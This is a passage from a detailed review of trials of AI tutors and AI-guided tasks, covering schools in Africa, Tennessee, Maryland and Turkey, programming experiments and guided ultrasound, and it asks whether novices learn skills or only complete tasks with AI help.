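Rori is more structured than Copilot. It has over 500 short lessons, each with a brief explanation and practice questions that build on one another. A pupil who gets stuck receives a hint, then a worked solution. Language models help the software interpret what pupils type and let pupils chat about their goals, but the lessons follow a fixed curriculum.

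Eleven of the network's schools took part, with five randomly assigned to use Rori and six to carry on as usual. Pupils in the Rori schools got a phone for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall, with a teacher in the room mainly to fix technical problems. All pupils took the same 35-question test in early February and late August 2023, a period reported in the paper as eight months.

| Group | Pupils with both tests | First test | Second test | Gain |
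|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rori | 236 | 20.29 | 25.42 | 5.13 |
| Control | 241 | 20.20 | 22.32 | 2.12 |

The difference in gains is three questions out of 35, or 0.36 SD. School hours were the same in both groups, but the Rori pupils probably did more mathematics, because they used study hall for it. Like the Nigerian trial, this one therefore measures the combined effect of tutoring and extra practice.

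The result is also less certain than the paper's p-value of under 0.001 suggests. Henkel and colleagues analyzed the pupils as if each one had been randomly assigned, but only the eleven schools were. Pupils at one school share teachers and timetables, so a single very good or very bad school could shift the average a lot. Also, 160 of the 637 pupils (25 percent) missed the second test, mostly because of irregular attendance. The rate was 30 percent at the Rori schools and 20 percent at the control schools, and the pupils who missed the test had started with lower scores. Henkel and colleagues argue that this should not affect the result because they compared gains instead of final scores, but that holds only if the missing pupils would have improved as much as the others.

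All grades also took the same test, and some older pupils got full marks the first time, so their scores could not rise. A larger trial could resolve much of this. *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts*, a project page from J-PAL, a research network that runs trials on poverty, proposes one.

### Gemini in Sierra Leone

A newer trial avoids the problem of extra hours. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone's Port Loko District. Within each school and year group, half of the mathematics classes were randomly assigned to use Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini, in two of their four weekly lessons. The other classes kept their ordinary lessons, so both groups had the same timetabled mathematics time.

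Teachers again had a large role. They introduced the topic, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion at the end, while pupils worked with Gemini in pairs. Teachers in both groups had the same training, and many taught classes in both, so better-trained teachers are unlikely to explain the result.

After an average of about 15 hours of use, the Gemini classes were 0.26 standard deviations ahead. Over 90 percent of the pupils who took the first test also took the second, and an outside company wrote and scored both tests. This makes the trial stronger than the other two in several ways, even though Google was testing its own product.

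But the margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, because the trial had only 48 classes. Pupils in grade 8 gained about 0.35 SD, while those in grade 7 did slightly worse than their control group, and Google and Fab AI do not explain the difference. Still, the trial found a similar average gain without extra lessons, which makes it more plausible that the Nigerian gain did not come only from the additional hours.

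### From standard deviations to years

The World Bank team's first post about the results described the Nigerian gain as "nearly two years of typical learning in just six weeks". The conversion comes from *Equivalent Years of Schooling* (Evans and Yuan, 2019), which aimed to provide a unit that a finance minister or a parent could understand. Evans and Yuan compared the reading scores of urban adults in Bolivia, Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam who had completed different numbers of school years. One standard deviation (SD) in reading corresponded to between 4.7 and 6.8 years of school, depending on the method, so one year corresponded to 0.15 to 0.21 SD.

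Dividing the Nigerian gain by those two rates gives the familiar range:

0.31 / 0.21 = 1.5 years

0.31 / 0.15 = 2.1 years

De Simone and colleagues calculate "1.5 to 2 years" slightly differently. They equate the English gain with 1.5 years and the gain on the whole test with 2, which implies a rate near the bottom of the range for both. The full "two years" therefore includes the questions on AI and digital skills, even though the yardstick measures reading.

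The result depends as much on the yearly rate as on what the pupils learned:

| Usual gain in a school year | Whole test (0.31 SD) | English only (0.24 SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD (hypothetical) | 3.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.15 SD (five countries, low estimate) | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 0.21 SD (five countries, high estimate) | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 0.30 SD (Finland or Texas) | 1.0 year | 0.8 years |
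| 0.60 SD (hypothetical) | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |

The same gain converts to more years of schooling where pupils normally learn less each year. Evans and Yuan estimate that pupils in Finland and Texas gain about 0.3 SD in reading a year. At that rate, the gain from the same six weeks would equal one year of schooling, or less than ten months for English alone.

The Sierra Leone trial is an extreme case. On the common scale the testers used, the control classes improved by only 0.007 SD over the nine weeks, which is indistinguishable from zero. By the same calculation, the Gemini classes gained 0.317 SD more. Dividing the second figure by the first would, implausibly, make nine weeks with Gemini worth about 45 ordinary nine-week periods, or eleven school years. Google and Fab AI instead use the same kind of benchmark as the World Bank and report 1.2 to 1.7 years.

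The yardstick also compares pupils tested immediately after a course with adults who may have left school decades ago and forgotten much of what they learned. The adults' test measured general reading, while most of the Nigerian test covered English topics from the curriculum for those weeks. Reading ability probably also varies more among adults with one to twelve years of school than among 15-year-olds in one year group, so 0.24 SD likely represents a smaller difference in English ability among the pupils than among the adults.

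"Two years in six weeks" means that the gap between the groups, in standard deviations, was about as wide as the reading gap between adults whose schooling differed by two years. It does not mean that the pupils mastered two years of the curriculum. Comparing the trial with other trials is more informative. Evans and Yuan (2022) reviewed randomised trials of education programmes in low- and middle-income countries and found a median effect of 0.10 SD, with a quarter of the effects above 0.23. The Nigerian gain in English is near the bottom of that top quarter, which is a very good result for 13 hours of work.

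### Learners with little access to experts

These trials suggest that people with few experts around them can learn from a general-purpose chatbot at low cost. The Nigerian pilot cost about $48 per pupil, and Henkel and colleagues put the additional cost of Rori at about $5. The gains in SD were not unusually large, and were smaller than Harvard's 0.63, although the tests differ too much for a close comparison. The gains were more valuable to these pupils because teaching was scarce and they would otherwise have learned very slowly, but there is no sign that the scarcity made them learn faster from the AI.

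In Nigeria, pupils with better earlier marks and pupils from better-off homes gained more from the tutoring. In Sierra Leone, the effect grew by about 0.2 SD for every standard deviation by which a pupil started ahead in mathematics. In the Taipei programming trial, by contrast, beginners gained most. De Simone and colleagues note that many of the poorer pupils had hardly used a computer before, and Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation and reading ability also matter. Learners who know very little also find it harder to understand the tutor's explanation and know what to ask next.

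The pupils also had more support than a person alone with a chatbot. Schools gave them a room, a device and a fixed time, and in Nigeria and Sierra Leone a teacher chose the topic and started the conversation. Ghana's pupils worked more independently, but their software had already put the lessons in order. A novice working alone would have to arrange all of this and decide what to learn first.

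## Why do large trials in ordinary schools and universities often find small gains or losses?

Pupils in the African trials had a room, a device and a fixed time to use the tutor, but recent American trials suggest that learners can have all three and still gain little. In Tennessee, a well-known AI tutor and the exercises that came with it raised mathematics scores by less than 0.1 SD over a school year, and pupils seldom asked the tutor for help. At the University of Maryland, students whose instructors offered an AI assistant got lower grades than students whose instructors did not. But the trial of instructors' own AI tools at 19 universities found a gain of about 0.3 SD.

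The November 2026 research review from Stanford University's AI Hub for Education covers 52 papers on AI in schools that can test cause and effect, up from 20 in the March edition. Five of the new studies looked at pupils using AI in American schools, which none in the March edition did, and the reviewers warn against generalising from so few. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) summarises the pattern in the March edition. AI often improves pupils' work while they have it, but the evidence on what they can do afterwards without it is limited and mixed. Tools that make pupils reason look more promising than general-purpose chatbots.

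### A tutor that pupils seldom asked

Khanmigo is the AI tutor of Khan Academy, an American non-profit that offers free online lessons and exercises. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of roughly four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The others kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and, in 14 of the schools, practice software without a chatbot.

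Students could open Khanmigo with one click from every exercise. It replied with hints and questions about the problem on the screen rather than answers.

Over a school year, pupils in the chosen year groups gained about 0.06 SD more than the others. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more. The difference between the two years could also be due to chance.

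These averages include pupils who improved enough to leave the remedial sessions and so stopped using the program. In the second year, pupils in the chosen year groups were in the sessions for about 61 percent of the time. Dividing the gain by that share gives an estimate for a pupil who took part all year:

0.084 SD / 0.61 = about 0.14 SD

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan picks this as the number to remember, which is unsurprising because he founded and runs Khan Academy. The calculation is legitimate, but it only rescales the same result, and the figure is too high if pupils kept some of the benefit after they left.

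The exercises alone could explain the whole gain. In the second year, pupils with access practised on Khan Academy for an average of 10.8 hours before their tests and gained about 0.008 SD per hour. Eames and colleagues (2026), whose work Oreopoulos and Low use as a benchmark, studied Khan Academy without Khanmigo. They estimated an average gain of 0.005 SD per hour, and 0.009 in classrooms where pupils mastered the most skills for the time they practised.

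The tutor may have added so little because pupils seldom wrote to it. For 563 pupils in the second year, the researchers matched each message to the exercise the pupil was doing. Although 96 percent had written to Khanmigo at least once, the median pupil sent it nothing on two-thirds of the days they practised, and wrote to it in only 17 percent of the exercises in which they made a mistake.

Pupils also wrote little in most of their messages. About 39 percent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Others asked for a joke or an essay on the history of pizza. Oreopoulos and Low point out that a bare answer does not always mean the pupil was bored, because a tutor that keeps asking questions tends to get short answers.

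In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself shortly after a page loaded. Pupils sent no more messages than before, so the extra click needed to open it does not seem to have been the obstacle.

Stanford researchers had even more trouble with an AI reading tutor for younger children. Two school districts expected pupils to use it for two half-hour sessions a week, but pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), Robinson, who led the study, explains that pupils never came close to using the tutor enough to show whether it works. Human tutors who encouraged the children got them to use it more, but the children's reading did not improve.

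### Help that starts by itself

A tutor can offer help before a student asks for it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes the British trial of Google's LearnLM, in which help started automatically whenever a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, used a mathematics platform called Eedi at five secondary schools for seven weeks in 2025. Google and Eedi ran the trial and randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive written hints matched to their errors and 74 to have a live text conversation. For each conversation, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor or LearnLM, and a human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages before it was sent.

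The tutors sent 76.4 percent of LearnLM's drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters altered, often to remove an emoji. They later reviewed their corrections and found five factual errors among 3,617 drafts. After a session with LearnLM, pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2 percent of the time, compared with 60.7 percent after a session with a human tutor alone and 56.2 percent after a written hint. The advantage over hints is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the advantage over human tutors might be.

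LearnLM achieved this result with an expert tutor reviewing its drafts, and the tutor may have mattered more than the approval rate suggests. The most common reason for editing a draft, given for 44 percent of edits, was to adjust the pace before the pupil lost patience. LearnLM tended to keep asking pupils about their reasoning after they had found the answer and wanted to move on. Without the tutor, some of these pupils might have stopped replying.

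Oreopoulos and colleagues tested automatic help without a human in between. In March 2026, more than 6,000 pupils in the Khanmigo trial's district spent a class on a practice platform called NUMI. The researchers randomly gave some of them an AI tutor, which appeared beside each exercise and led them through the problem in steps after a mistake. They also required some pupils to get three questions in a row right before moving on, which made it pointless to get an answer from the tutor without understanding it.

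Pupils with the tutor were more likely to get their next attempt right after a mistake, and needed fewer attempts to recover. But they took longer to recover, and finished about one fewer question in the first exercise. A week later, among pupils who had to get three questions in a row right, those who had used the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on a question of the type they had practised first. That gain is only marginally significant, but it is about as large as the benefit of having practised the topic at all, so it is not trivial for one lesson.

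Low use therefore explains only part of the small gains. Pupils on NUMI had the tutor just when they needed it, and the benefit was still modest. Similarly, *Interact More, Learn More?*, a trial in an introductory marketing course, reports in its abstract that a university AI tutor made no significant difference to performance, and that students who used it more did no better than those who used it less.

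### Lower grades at Maryland

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a trial that found a loss. In autumn 2025 they grouped 30 University of Maryland instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half to add an AI assistant to their course websites. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the instructor selected. The 2,379 students could choose whether to use it.

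Where the researchers could compare sections of the same course, grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant. Participation in online activities such as discussions, quizzes and assignments was 0.90 SD lower, and students were active on the course website on fewer days. Across all the courses, including those that could only be compared with a similar course, grades were 0.29 SD lower, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The abstract of the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the 0.37 SD figure for grades, while a newer version gives both.

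Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant replaced activities that help students learn. About 74 percent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent for practice or test preparation, and under 1 percent for feedback on the student's own work. Users were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions.

But hardly anyone used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, draws attention to a figure inside the paper: only about 15 percent of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. If the assistant harmed only the students who opened it, their grades must have fallen enormously to pull the average down by 0.29 SD:

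0.29 SD / 0.15 = about 1.9 SD

A fall of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the third percentile. Bartanen argues that one or two chats with a study assistant should have had an effect close to zero, and that readers could reasonably dismiss the findings for that reason alone.

The assistant might have affected students who never used it. For example, instructors who expected it to answer questions could have set fewer online discussions, which would reduce recorded participation whatever the students did. Chance is another possible explanation. The researchers randomised 30 instructors, so a few who marked strictly or seldom used the course website could shift the averages considerably, even with thousands of students in the data.

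Bartanen also objects to calling this tutoring. The assistant had a mode that guided students towards an answer, but by default it just gave the answer, and only two instructors had the guiding mode switched on at the end of the term. The trial is good evidence that students ignore an optional assistant, but weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades.

### Tools that instructors designed themselves

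Li and colleagues gave instructors much more control. Their trial involved 42 instructors and 7,200 students in subjects such as statistics and data analysis, over three terms from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Each instructor proposed an AI tool for their own course, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would use their tools immediately and which would wait a term. The instructors built coaches that asked questions, tutors for exam practice, and role-plays in which students had to get information from simulated clients or managers.

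The researchers compared each class's exam results with those from earlier terms, when the same instructor had taught the same course, and then compared these changes between the two groups. The gain was 0.32 SD in the analysis of individual students and 0.26 SD in the analysis of class averages, with a 95 percent interval from 0.02 to 0.51. The class-average figure is safer because, in classes that used AI, the individual data leave out students who did not agree to share their scores, while the averages include them.

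Li and colleagues used supervised exams to keep AI out of the results, and they dropped ten classes whose tests might have let students use it. They had not planned this exclusion in advance. It is sensible, but it left 44 classes (counting repeat terms separately) in the main comparison, and adding or removing a few could change the estimate noticeably.

Li and colleagues credit the gain to instructors' knowledge of their own students. That is plausible, but the trial had no classes using a standard chatbot or a tool designed by someone else for comparison. Instructors with a new tool may also have put more work into the course that term. All of them had volunteered, so the result may not apply to colleagues who would rather not use AI.

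The purpose of the tools may have mattered as much as who made them. When asked what they valued, nearly half of the students who replied mentioned practice and exam preparation, but only a ninth of the requests at Maryland were for these. Use was uneven here too, with one instructor saying that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once". The researchers found no change in measured engagement. The average can evidently rise even when many students take little interest.

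### What the tutor replaced, and what the test covered

The trials also differ in what the comparison group was doing and in how the researchers measured learning.

| Trial | Use of the AI | Comparison group | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo | Messages in 17% of exercises with a mistake (median) | Same remedial sessions, often with other software | Broad mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
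| Maryland | About 15% of students ever opened it | Same or similar courses | Course grades | −0.37 SD (same course), −0.29 SD (all courses) |
| Instructors' own tools | Uneven | Same kind of course, with AI a term later | Supervised course exams | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |
| LearnLM with tutors | Automatic after a first wrong answer | Written hints | First question on the next topic | 66.2% right against 56.2% |

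In Nigeria, the tutoring added about 13 hours of English to the school term. In Tennessee, Khanmigo added no time, because both groups attended the same sessions. Many control pupils were already practising on software that adapted to their level, so the Khanmigo figure measures the advantage of one remedial program over others. A trial that compared Khanmigo with no extra help would probably have found a larger effect.

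The choice of test affects the measured gain, because improving on one kind of problem adds little to the score on an exam that covers a whole subject. The Tennessee pupils took a national test of middle-school mathematics, and older tutoring software also had smaller effects on tests of this sort. However, Khan Academy used the scores to choose each pupil's exercises, so practice and test were not entirely separate. Tennessee's own annual exam has no such link to the exercises, and the researchers plan to add its results.

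The LearnLM trial clearly shows how quickly a gain can shrink. When pupils retried the question they had just got wrong, 93 percent succeeded after a session with LearnLM, compared with 65 percent after a written hint. By the first question of the next topic, the gap had fallen from about 28 percentage points to 10, so measuring only the retry would have made the tutor look much more effective.

### Would a motivated adult meet the same limits?

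The safety argument concerns an adult who wants a particular skill enough to keep working at it alone, whereas the Tennessee pupils had not chosen to be in a remedial class. Oreopoulos and Low think that many pupils avoided asking for help because it took effort immediately and the benefit came much later, if at all. Someone with a goal of their own has a better reason to ask and can put in more time. An adult studying for two hours an evening would pass the pupils' 10.8 hours for the year within a week. Khan told Chalkbeat that the trial had highlighted "how much motivation matters". Low engagement among these pupils is therefore weak evidence about such an adult.

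Averages can also mislead when the concern is about a few people. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes what education researchers call the "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about one student in twenty uses a learning program as much as its makers recommend. Such low use is a serious fault in a product for whole schools, but it is much less reassuring about misuse, where the concern is the few people who persist.

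Heavy users' higher scores don't prove that more use raises scores either. Barshay describes Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that an Arizona school district gave to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But teachers chose which pupils to set problems for, and keen pupils might have done better even without the software.

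Trials in which willing adults use the tutor are a better guide. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam that paid them according to their results. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after a period of reading, and some could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, a summary of the experiment, reports that the gains were largest for students who knew little at the start but managed their own study well.

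That is close to the gain of about 0.3 SD in StudentBench and below the 0.63 SD at Harvard. Low engagement is one limit on gains, and these studies mostly removed it by scheduling the work or paying for good results. Their gains are several times the Khanmigo trial's, but most are typical of human tutoring.

Some of the other obstacles would affect motivated adults as much as unmotivated pupils. Khan Academy's leaders have acknowledged that pupils often struggled to put their questions into words, and beginners of any age have this difficulty because they do not yet know what is relevant. Adults teaching themselves may also not notice their mistakes, whereas the platforms in these trials marked every answer. Eedi even gave LearnLM the misconception behind each error, which helps to explain why LearnLM made so few mistakes. A person learning a specialised practical skill at home would not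 have that information.

An adult learning outside a university has no seminar to skip and no instructor to stop emailing, so an AI tutor cannot replace either. It could still replace some of the learner's own effort, though Fischer and colleagues found no such loss in reading, at least among students who knew that an exam was coming.

Not having an instructor to design the tool may matter less than the 19-university result suggests, since the general-purpose models in StudentBench came close to expert tutors. But students preparing for an exam know they will have to work without the AI, while an adult with a job to finish may not plan to, and may be content to let the AI supply each step.

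## Must a novice learn the skill, or only follow the coach?

Suppose someone has one office computer to repair and a chatbot that will stay available until the computer works. This person only has to follow instructions and describe what happens, not become a technician. If they have forgotten everything a week later, the computer will still work, but a test without the AI would show that they had learned nothing. That would be a bad result for a school, where pupils go to learn skills they can use afterwards, but it is a poor guide to what an untrained person can get done with a chatbot's help.

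Assisted performance can improve while retained skill declines. A trial known for showing harm to learning may therefore also show a large gain in the work novices completed with assistance.

### Mathematics in a Turkish high school

One such trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, report that GPT-4 greatly improved pupils' work while they had access to it, but that one version lowered their scores once they lost access. PNAS published the paper in 2025, and an earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the trial's design.

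Nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15 percent of the term's mathematics. A teacher went over a topic at the board, and pupils practised on a set of exercises before sitting an exam without books or laptops. Every exam question resembled one of the exercises. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

The classes differed only in the practice period. Some had just their textbook and notes. Others had a plain chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a version with safeguards. Teachers had written out the correct solutions and common mistakes for it, and it was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. The school assigns pupils to its ordinary classes at random, so each pupil's group was also random.

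Pupils averaged 28 out of 100 on the exercises without AI, 42 with the plain chatbot and about 65 with the safeguarded one. In the exam that followed, pupils who had used the plain chatbot averaged 27, while the other two groups averaged 32. The plain chatbot raised scores by about 0.5 SD while pupils could use it and lowered them by about 0.2 SD afterwards. The safeguarded version raised exercise scores by about 1.3 SD but made no difference in the exam. The paper's abstract reports the same differences as gains of 48 and 127 percent and a loss of 17 percent, relative to the low scores of the group without AI.

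Bastani and colleagues conclude that the plain chatbot harmed learning because pupils used it as a crutch and did not engage with the material. They also examined whether it had taught pupils its own mistakes. When they sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51 percent of the time. If its mistakes had caused the harm, pupils should have done worst on exam questions that matched the exercises it got wrong. Reasoning errors, which were most of its mistakes, had almost no such effect, and arithmetic errors had a small one at most.

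The plain chatbot's mistakes did affect practice scores. The researchers estimate that it raised scores by about 36 points on exercises it always got right, as much as the safeguarded version did, but that pupils did about 9 points worse than those with only a textbook on exercises where its reasoning was always wrong. Current models rarely get school exercises wrong, so a plain chatbot would probably improve practice scores much more today. There is no reason to think exam scores would rise too, because pupils who copied a correct answer seem to have learned about as little as pupils who copied a wrong one.

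Pupils misjudged how the chatbots had affected their learning. Those who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the safeguarded one thought they had done better in the exam, although they had not. Both versions narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger pupils during practice, but not in the exam.

### Developers learning a new library

Working programmers showed a similar loss in an Anthropic experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The 52 participants used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio and were told to work as fast as they could. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without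 AI.

The developers with AI took about 23 minutes on average and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All 26 developers with AI finished the second program, compared with 22 of the 26 without, which might also be due to chance. The difference on the quiz was clearer, with the AI group scoring 0.74 SD lower. Anthropic's summary gives this gap as 17 percent, but 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is about 15 percentage points.

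The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without the assistant had run into more errors while they worked and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. Someone who has only followed instructions that work will lack this practice when the instructions fail.

An earlier pilot with 20 people found larger effects. Within the time limit, 90 percent of the people with AI finished both programs, compared with 60 percent of those without it, but the AI group scored 1.7 SD lower on the quiz. Many of those without AI got stuck on ordinary Python unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about it before the main experiment. The hints made sense for a study of learning, but the pilot was arguably a more realistic test of what people can finish, because beginners get stuck on all sorts of things besides the one they set out to learn.

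The assistant did not affect everyone's learning equally. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
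| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| No AI | 26 | about 25 min | about 65% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who scored better may already have been better programmers. Even if the approach did affect the scores, the seven who asked about concepts learned only about as much as people without AI, in slightly less time. The fastest group had the AI do all the work and learned far less.

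Other experiments also link AI help to weaker performance later without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI improved people's immediate work but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, 41 percent of the students who used ChatGPT could not recall any line of code from their own submissions two days later, compared with 4 percent of the others. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked, though weaker solvers may have asked more often.

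These findings all count against AI as a teacher, but the ChatGPT group still handed in better programs. Similarly, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI had made possible for them, and 36.9 percent described work that had been beyond their reach. These are self-reports from people who could already program, so they show little about novices.

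Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which need fewer questions from the user than a chat assistant does. Several developers spent a long time writing to the assistant, up to 11 minutes in total, and may have learned something by working out what to ask. An agent that did the work for them would save that time but also take away that chance to learn.

### Guided heart and lung scans

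In programming and school mathematics, the AI can do the entire task, so people unsurprisingly finish more with its help. Ultrasound is a harder test because a person has to hold the probe. To image the heart, the operator presses the probe against the chest, then slides and tilts it until the screen shows one of several standard views. The ribs, breathing and heart position differ slightly in every patient. Sonographers study for at least two years.

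In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025), eight nurses who had never used ultrasound received half a day of training and practised on up to nine patients each. They then scanned the hearts of 240 patients in New York and Bordeaux with guidance software, and experts scanned the same patients without it. Five cardiologists rated the scans without knowing who had made them. They judged all 240 of the nurses' scans good enough to assess the four main points: the size of the left ventricle, its function, the size of the right ventricle, and any fluid around the heart. The nurses did worst on the large vein below the heart, where 78 percent of their scans were usable, compared with 98 percent of the experts'.

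Lung scans produced a similar result. In *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues, 2025), 98.3 percent of guided scans of 176 patients were usable, which was not significantly different from the experts' rate. Nurses, medical assistants and other non-doctors did 138 of the guided scans after a half-hour talk and two and a half hours of supervised practice. Doctors who already had experience of lung ultrasound did the other 38. Only three guided scans failed, so at least 135 of the non-doctors' scans were usable.

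The guidance software could assess the images directly. In the heart trial, it received images from the probe in real time, identified parts of the anatomy, and showed the probe's current position beside the correct one. When an image was good enough, the software recorded it automatically. The lung software also labelled structures on the screen and showed a meter that rose as the image improved. The nurse did not have to describe anything or know what a good image looked like.

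In the heart trial, 99.7 percent of the clips that the software recorded automatically were usable, compared with 40.5 percent of those the nurses chose to record themselves. This suggests that much of the judgement came from the software, although the lower figure is not a fair measure of the nurses' skill, because they probably recorded by hand mostly when a view was hard to get. The nurses also made good scans from the start of the trial, without a long period of improvement.

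The nurses' half day of training did not replace a sonographer's two years, because sonographers learn many things these nurses did not, and a cardiologist still had to interpret the images. The software's maker paid for the heart trial. The trial had no group of novices scanning without guidance, so it cannot show how much of the success was due to the software. Trost and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that unguided novices need more training and get worse images.

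Guidance was less successful away from large hospitals. Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, trained ten novices in rural Australia with online lessons and about a day of practice. Of the 181 patients they scanned, 72 percent had usable images from beside the breastbone, 55 percent had usable images from near the tip of the heart, and 45 percent had good images from both. Wright and colleagues suggest that their novices lacked the everyday contact with specialists that hospital staff have. They also describe an intensive-care study in which training was a ten-minute introduction and 28 to 53 percent of images were usable, depending on the view. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice*, a small 2026 study, guidance helped experienced users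 but not novices, who probably could not yet control the probe well enough to follow it and still needed to be taught the basic movements.

Following the software may teach people something too. Kumar, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, lent portable scanners to 38 junior doctors at Stanford for two weeks, half with guidance software and half without. The doctors used them only about five times each. The researchers then tested them on a different make of scanner to see whether the skill transferred. The guided group took a median of about 152 seconds to find five views of the heart. The unguided group took about 266 seconds, no faster than when they started. The guided group's images also scored better, with a median of 15 out of 25 compared with 11. The evidence is promising, but the trial was small, five doctors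 missed the final test, and everyone scanned the same volunteer.

One plausible reason these doctors improved when the Turkish pupils did not is that the software told them where to move the probe, but they still had to move it themselves and saw at once how the image changed. A pupil who copies an answer has done none of the mathematics. Colonoscopy may be closer to the pupils' case, because the software finds and marks suspicious growths for the doctor. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, a study of surgical training, cites observational evidence that doctors found growths less reliably on their own after a period of using such software.

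### Faults that nobody foresaw

Guided ultrasound works because every patient's heart is in roughly the same place and the developers knew in advance what each view should look like. The lung software learned from about 20,000 images that experts had labelled. Repair work is less predictable. The US Air Force tried to make it easier for unskilled people long before language models existed.

By the late 1980s, military aircraft were becoming more complicated, but trainees had no extra time to learn about them. One response was to give technicians step-by-step instructions, known as job aids, and machines that diagnosed their own faults. Parker, in *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting*, a paper from an Air Force research laboratory, explains that this was not enough because even the best designers cannot foresee every fault, let alone every combination of faults. Sooner or later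 a technician meets a fault that the instructions don't cover. By then, relying on the instructions has given the technician "a false sense of security" and kept them from gaining the expertise to manage alone.

Parker was making the case for Sherlock, the laboratory's own training software, and so had a reason to stress the weaknesses of the alternative. But the problem seems to have been common. When a test failed in the workshop, the repair the official manual prescribed rarely worked, and technicians then had to think for themselves.

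A conversational model weakens the first part of the argument because its designers do not have to write down each fault in advance. For example, a computer may connect to the network but reject every secure website. A checklist may cover only the cable, the router and the lookup service. Unlike Parker's job aids, a model could request the error message, find that it mentions an expired certificate, and suggest checking the computer's clock, since a computer set to the wrong year treats valid certificates as out of date. If the clock is right, the model can propose another test.

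There is some evidence that novices can solve problems by asking an AI assistant for help. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the four developers who kept asking the assistant to fix their errors were slow and learned little, but they finished. The UK AI Security Institute's results on laboratory problems also suggest that models can give good answers based on a novice's question and a photograph. Neither tested novices with a strange fault in real equipment, though, so we can only infer how far this ability extends to physical work.

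A model is still limited by the information it receives. The ultrasound software received every image, but a chatbot that needs the voltage at a particular point has to rely on the novice, who may measure the wrong point and report the number confidently. An expert standing beside the novice would see the mistake, but the chatbot would apply sound reasoning to a reading from the wrong place.

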